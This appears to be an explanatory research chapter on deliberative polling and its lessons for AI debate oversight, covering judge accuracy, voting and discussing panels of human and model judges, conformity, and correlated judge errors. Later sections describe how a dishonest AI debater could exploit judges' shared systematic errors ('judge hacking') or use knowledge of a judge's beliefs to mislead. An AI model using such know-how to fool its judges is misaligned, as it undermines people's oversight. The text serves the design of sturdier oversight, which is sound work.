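Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, are the largest experiments in which ordinary people hear opposing cases under fixed rules. They estimate what people would think after studying an issue and questioning experts who disagree, whereas an ordinary poll records what people think now, often about issues they have hardly considered. The participants are in much the same position as a debate judge, except that they also argue with each other. A designer of AI debates can copy this by having a panel of judges decide the verdict, either after discussing it or simply by voting.

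### How a deliberative poll works

Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, analyses a poll that took place in a hotel outside Brussels shortly before the European Parliament elections of June 2009. It followed the usual steps:

1. In April, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 3,000 EU citizens and recorded their views. The organisers invited 600 of them, chosen at random, and 348 came.
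2. The participants received briefing papers on two issues, immigration and climate change. In a deliberative poll, these papers set out the arguments on both sides.
3. Over three days, they discussed the issues in groups of about 25. Each group had a trained moderator, and interpreters let people speak their own languages.
4. After the group discussions, they questioned politicians and specialists with different viewpoints.
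5. They answered the survey again on arrival, at the end of the event and two months after the elections. A control group of 729 people who did not attend answered only the first and last surveys.

Compared with the control group, the participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable towards the EU, although the EU was not one of the two issues they discussed. Three days as guests at an EU-funded event may have improved their opinion of it without any argument, so a change of mind is not always a response to what the speakers said.

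### Why a changed opinion is not a correct verdict

Organisers usually measure how far opinions moved and how much people learned, but neither is the same as judge accuracy. Whether the EU should admit more immigrants has no known correct answer to check against, so a large shift in opinion could be progress or a mistake. Factual questions do have right answers, but a participant might learn how much carbon a country emits and still accept a bad argument about how to reduce it.

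Research on the Citizens' Initiative Review, a related kind of panel that Oregon set up in 2009, comes closer to measuring accuracy. A group of voters spends four or five days hearing from neutral experts and from advocates for and against a ballot measure, then writes a one-page statement for other voters. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled experiments on 13 of these panels, with 10,872 respondents. The researchers randomly chose some voters to read the statement and gave the rest the official voter guide or nothing. All respondents then judged whether factual claims about the measure were true or false. Each answer was scored from −2 (confident and wrong) to +2 (confident and right).

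Reading the statement improved people's scores, with slightly smaller gains among ethnic minorities and some income groups. A written summary can therefore help people who never heard the discussion, which is encouraging for debates that a judge reads later. But the claims in the test came from the statements. The experiments measured how well readers absorbed and believed a source written to be accurate, whereas a debate judge must decide which of two sources to believe.

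### Online meetings and automated moderators

Deliberative polls allow a closer comparison of channels than most experiments on group work, because organisers can keep the topic and briefing papers the same. In *Online versus Face-to-Face Deliberation*, Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar compare two national polls on American foreign policy, one online and one in person. Both used random samples, identical briefing papers and nearly identical questionnaires. The researchers expected the online discussions to change people in similar ways to the in-person ones, but less.

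The groups still differed in timing. The in-person groups met in mid-January 2003, while the online groups talked over the preceding month. Any gap in the results could come from spreading the discussion out rather than from the medium.

*Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, randomly assigned 671 Finns to meetings in person, Zoom meetings with a human moderator, or an online platform with an automated one. The participants discussed four citizens' initiatives on drug policy and fuel prices in groups of about ten. The researchers expected opinions and knowledge to change equally in all three conditions. Equality is hard to demonstrate with this sample because each condition had only about 22 groups and members of a group influence each other, so the study could miss a moderate difference.

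*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes an automated platform, developed at Stanford, on which about ten people meet by video. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue, and each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. The software prompts people who have been silent and intervenes when someone is uncivil. It also asks the group members whether they have covered the arguments for and against a proposal before moving on, much as Michael and colleagues let their judges decide when to end a debate. Finally, the group picks two questions for the experts. At an ordinary speaking rate, 45 seconds is about 110 words, close to the limit per turn in several AI debate experiments.

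In 2021, 962 Americans used the platform to discuss climate and energy in 104 groups, and 661 others served as a control group. The participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. They also came to agree more with four factual statements about the climate, and those most opposed to climate action at the start changed their views the most. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators.

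Short timed turns evidently don't stop people from changing their minds. But every group followed the same rules, so the results can't show whether 45 seconds is better than two minutes, or whether the queue and the nudges made any difference.

### What changes people's minds

A deliberative poll combines reading, group discussion, expert sessions and casual conversation, so the overall change in opinion doesn't show which of them caused it. Some researchers, such as Farrar and others in 2010, have run experiments to separate their effects. Sanders instead used participants' survey answers to test five explanations: the people who attended were unusually persuadable, they gained knowledge, some groups had better discussions, members conformed to their group, or the experts and politicians swayed them. None of these explained the changes across all the issues. The test relied partly on participants'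 own ratings of the discussions, which may be a poor guide to what influenced them.

The evidence linking knowledge to opinion change is particularly mixed. In *Deliberation and Learning*, a study of 22 polls, Luskin and Fishkin note that the people who know most at the end often account for a disproportionate share of the change in average opinion. But in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) found almost no link between learning and opinion change in a 2004 poll on issues such as the Iraq war and free trade. Westwood suggests that these participants already had strong views, whereas most polls concern obscure subjects that people have to learn about before they can form a view. If that is right, a debate judge who starts with no opinion will depend more on the information she receives than one who has already taken a side.

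The 264 people in Westwood's study met in 15 online groups, by voice only, for five one-hour sessions. Coders rated how well each statement was justified and noted whether the speaker was addressing a particular person. About 75% of the statements to one person had a qualified or sophisticated justification, compared with 41% of those to the whole group.

Justified arguments aimed at a particular person predicted how that person's opinion would change. For each such argument from someone more liberal, the person addressed ended up 0.2 to 0.3 points more liberal on a five-point scale. Arguments from more conservative people were associated with smaller shifts, on three of the four issues tested. However, speakers chose whom to address, and they may have picked people who already seemed to be wavering.

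An AI debater can tailor its arguments to a judge's beliefs only if it has information about them. Michael and colleagues showed debaters their judge's current probabilities, whereas Carro and colleagues hid their judges' beliefs. Westwood's result suggests that seeing a judge's beliefs could help debaters make more persuasive arguments, but it would also help a dishonest debater.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied a larger set of conversations on the Stanford platform, with 617 people in 116 groups. A language model rated 6,232 statements for how far they supported the proposal, how well they justified it and how novel they were. When a group's statements were one point more supportive on a 0–2 scale, its members' average opinion shifted about 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a 0–10 scale. The link was stronger when the statements were better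 justified. Novelty made no detectable difference.

On average, 28% of participants said nothing about a given proposal. Like debate judges, they only listened, and their opinions still moved with the group's statements, by about 1.2 points. The estimated effect of justification was about twice as large for them, but this estimate was imprecise.

The language model scored justification by whether a statement contained examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can support a false claim as easily as a true one, so these results may not show that good reasoning changes minds. Some people may also have changed their minds earlier, while reading the briefing papers, and then defended their new views in the discussion.

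Goyal and colleagues also analysed two polls run with the technology company Meta to see how much deliberation rearranges opinions. They ranked participants from most to least favourable on each question, before and after, and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ. It equals 1 if nobody changes places. If s is the share of pairs of people who swap places,

$$s=\frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

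In the larger poll, which had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, the median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group. About 38% of pairs therefore swapped places with deliberation and 35% without it. The difference is probably real, since it appeared on 69 of 71 questions. But people swapped places almost as often without deliberation, because answers to a survey question vary from one occasion to the next. Without a control group, researchers who ask judges the same question before and after a debate could mistake this ordinary variation for an effect of the debate.

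### Single judges and questions with known answers

Like a deliberative poll, the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues recorded what people believed before and after they heard both sides, but its questions had right answers. It covered ten topics, including nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. The judges first chose between a true and a false general belief, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific claims. In one pair, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them but gave up.

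The researchers call judges who held the true general belief "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific claim in three rounds of 100-word turns. The turns were simultaneous to avoid the second-speaker bias the team had found in 2025. The researchers wrote the claims from specialist sources but did not have experts check them.

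Of the 507 people in the study, 92 judged a debate alone and 80 questioned a consultant. Only the debate group's accuracy rose, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing could explain part of that rise, but the individual changes are evidence against it being the main explanation.

| | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

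After a debate, judges switched towards the truth more than three times as often as away from it, whereas judges who were guessing would have switched about equally often in both directions. The consultancy figures look as if judges followed whatever the consultant said. Even so, consultancy raised judges' average confidence more than debate did (from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68).

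Debate improved accuracy most among erroneous judges, from 20% to 44%, though they were still wrong more often than right. Grounded judges improved from 62% to 70%.

### Panels that vote

If several judges make independent errors, a majority vote can be more accurate than any of them. When each of three judges has a probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

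By Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, if judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven is right 71% of the time. But if each judge is right only 45% of the time, a majority of three does worse than a single judge and is right 43% of the time.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by grouping 216 of their human judges into 72 panels of three. The judges on each panel had read the same debate separately, and the researchers combined the judges' existing answers.

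| Voting rule | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Panel accuracy rose by about 19 points under both rules, while the same people's individual accuracy rose by only 13. The panels gained more because a majority vote amplifies the view most judges hold. It lowered the panels' accuracy before the debate, when most judges were wrong, and raised it afterwards, when most were right.

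The final scores better show what voting adds. Of the people who answered the question they had just seen debated, 58.6% were right. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. Voting improved on a typical judge by about four percentage points, but it took three judges instead of one. Weighting the votes by confidence added another 2.8 points, a difference of only two of the 72 panels, which could easily be chance.

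A panel's make-up mattered much more than the voting rule. Under weighted voting, panels with a grounded majority were right 86% of the time after the debate, compared with 44% for panels with an erroneous majority. A developer can't select the better panels without already knowing which general belief is true.

### Panels that discuss

Carro and colleagues also let some judges talk before giving a final answer. In one condition, groups of two to four people chatted online for three to ten minutes while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. In the other, one person exchanged short messages with two language models, each assigned to defend one of the claims.

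| Discussion | People | Right after the debate | Right after the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among people | 127 | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person and two models | 105 | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Neither change was statistically significant. Average confidence rose by about five points in both conditions, which is a drawback if a developer plans to keep only the confident verdicts.

People change their minds a good deal in deliberative polls, where they bring different experiences to the group and then question experts about whatever remains unclear. But members of a panel who have all read the same 600-word debate have little new information to give each other, which may be why discussion didn't help them more. A panel might benefit more from discussion if each judge had examined a different part of the evidence, or if the panel could question the debaters.

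### Model judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from language models acting as judges. Most of the models had already learned the relevant facts, so the researchers instructed some to hold the true general belief and others the false one.

Debate often pushed these judges further towards the belief they were told to hold. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it was assigned the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it was assigned the false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, because judges tended to defer to the only speaker they heard. Accuracy fell to 75% with the true belief and rose to 21% with the false one.

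Other models responded differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50% to 60% overall, and from 4% to 20% when it started with the false belief. GPT-4o also improved. GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6% when it started with the false belief, although it had gained from debate when it had no assigned belief. None of the three small open models improved significantly. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%, no better than chance, after reading debates without an assigned belief.

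The assigned beliefs make these results difficult to interpret. Each judge was instructed to answer from a particular perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Unlike a person with a mistaken belief, a model that kept the false belief may have done so because it was following instructions, rather than because the debate failed to convince it.

### Why correct minorities gave way

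Carro and colleagues next combined model judges into panels of three or seven, with one more judge on one side than on the other. In panels containing only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting produced small, statistically insignificant gains. Discussion barely changed accuracy when the judges did not have to agree. When they had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion.

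The judges tended to conform to the majority. In three-member panels, 25% of those in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Whether the minority was right had less effect than one would hope.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
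| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges with the correct answer gave way more often than judges with the wrong one, even though they had reported more confidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for that is weak, because the difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for confidence (p = 0.22). The judges were also talking as equals, with assigned beliefs and no reward for winning. The result is better evidence of conformity among copies of a model than of what happens when two capable debaters oppose each other.

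In the varied panels, wrong minorities changed their answers more often, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. The judges came from five models and also had different demographic descriptions, so either difference could explain these results. Some of the wrong judges may also have been easier to correct because they were never very committed. Judges assigned the false belief were least likely to follow it in the varied panels.

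The team did not test voting in varied panels, so it is unknown whether counting those judges' separate votes would have worked as well as discussion.

### Nine votes that count as two

Panels of seven judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Studies of model judges outside debate suggest why. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. Its best panel of three scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, which needed a third of the computation. The strongest models made mostly the same mistakes, so a majority vote rarely corrected one model's error. When models debated their verdicts, the group always did worse than its strongest member alone.

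*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that the best individual judge beat the panel, and attributes this to correlated errors. A standard formula gives a sense of how much correlation costs. If n votes have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent votes. Nine judges are therefore worth only two when r is 0.44. Adding more judges with the same correlation would barely help, since even an unlimited number would be worth 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

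Disagreement among AI judges reveals only some errors, so a developer who sends only split decisions to a person would miss others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* concludes that disagreement is an unreliable signal, because models with the same weakness will agree on the same wrong answer. Split decisions can also be common. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI judges was unanimous on only 38.3% of 60 debates, and the researchers did not rest their main conclusions on its verdicts.

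### Juries against judge hacking

Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), suggest that a diverse jury might make it harder for a dishonest debater to exploit systematic errors. A trick that works on one juror would have to work on most of them. If the jurors share the error, a larger jury makes the same mistake.

How much a jury helps depends on which errors its members share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a judge who is wrong about a small fraction of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Suppose each of three jurors is wrong about 5% of claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any of 100 claims.

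| Who decides | Claims judged wrongly | Expected openings among 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 5 |
| Majority of three, unrelated errors | 0.7% | Fewer than 1 |
| Majority of three, sharing four fifths of their errors | About 4% | 4 |

The second jury is only slightly safer than a single judge. On ordinary questions, both juries would be at least 96% accurate, so their average scores would barely differ, but a debater that looks for weak points would soon reveal the difference.

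Carro and colleagues' debaters could not do this, because they argued fixed claims and did not train on the verdicts. The researchers acknowledge that their results concern average cases, while Voudouris, Witte and Akata stress the worst claims a debater can reach. If the same five models judged every debate, a debater could also learn through training what persuades three of them and ignore the other two. Drawing each jury at random from a larger pool would make this harder, but only if its judges had different weaknesses.

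A developer can look for shared weaknesses before training by giving prospective jurors debates with known answers and counting how often they are wrong on the same debate. If two jurors each make mistakes in 20% of debates and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in 4%. If both are wrong in 15%, the second juror is right in only a quarter of the debates that the first gets wrong. The developer would need to repeat the count during training, because debaters that learn to win will increasingly choose arguments that mislead the jurors together.
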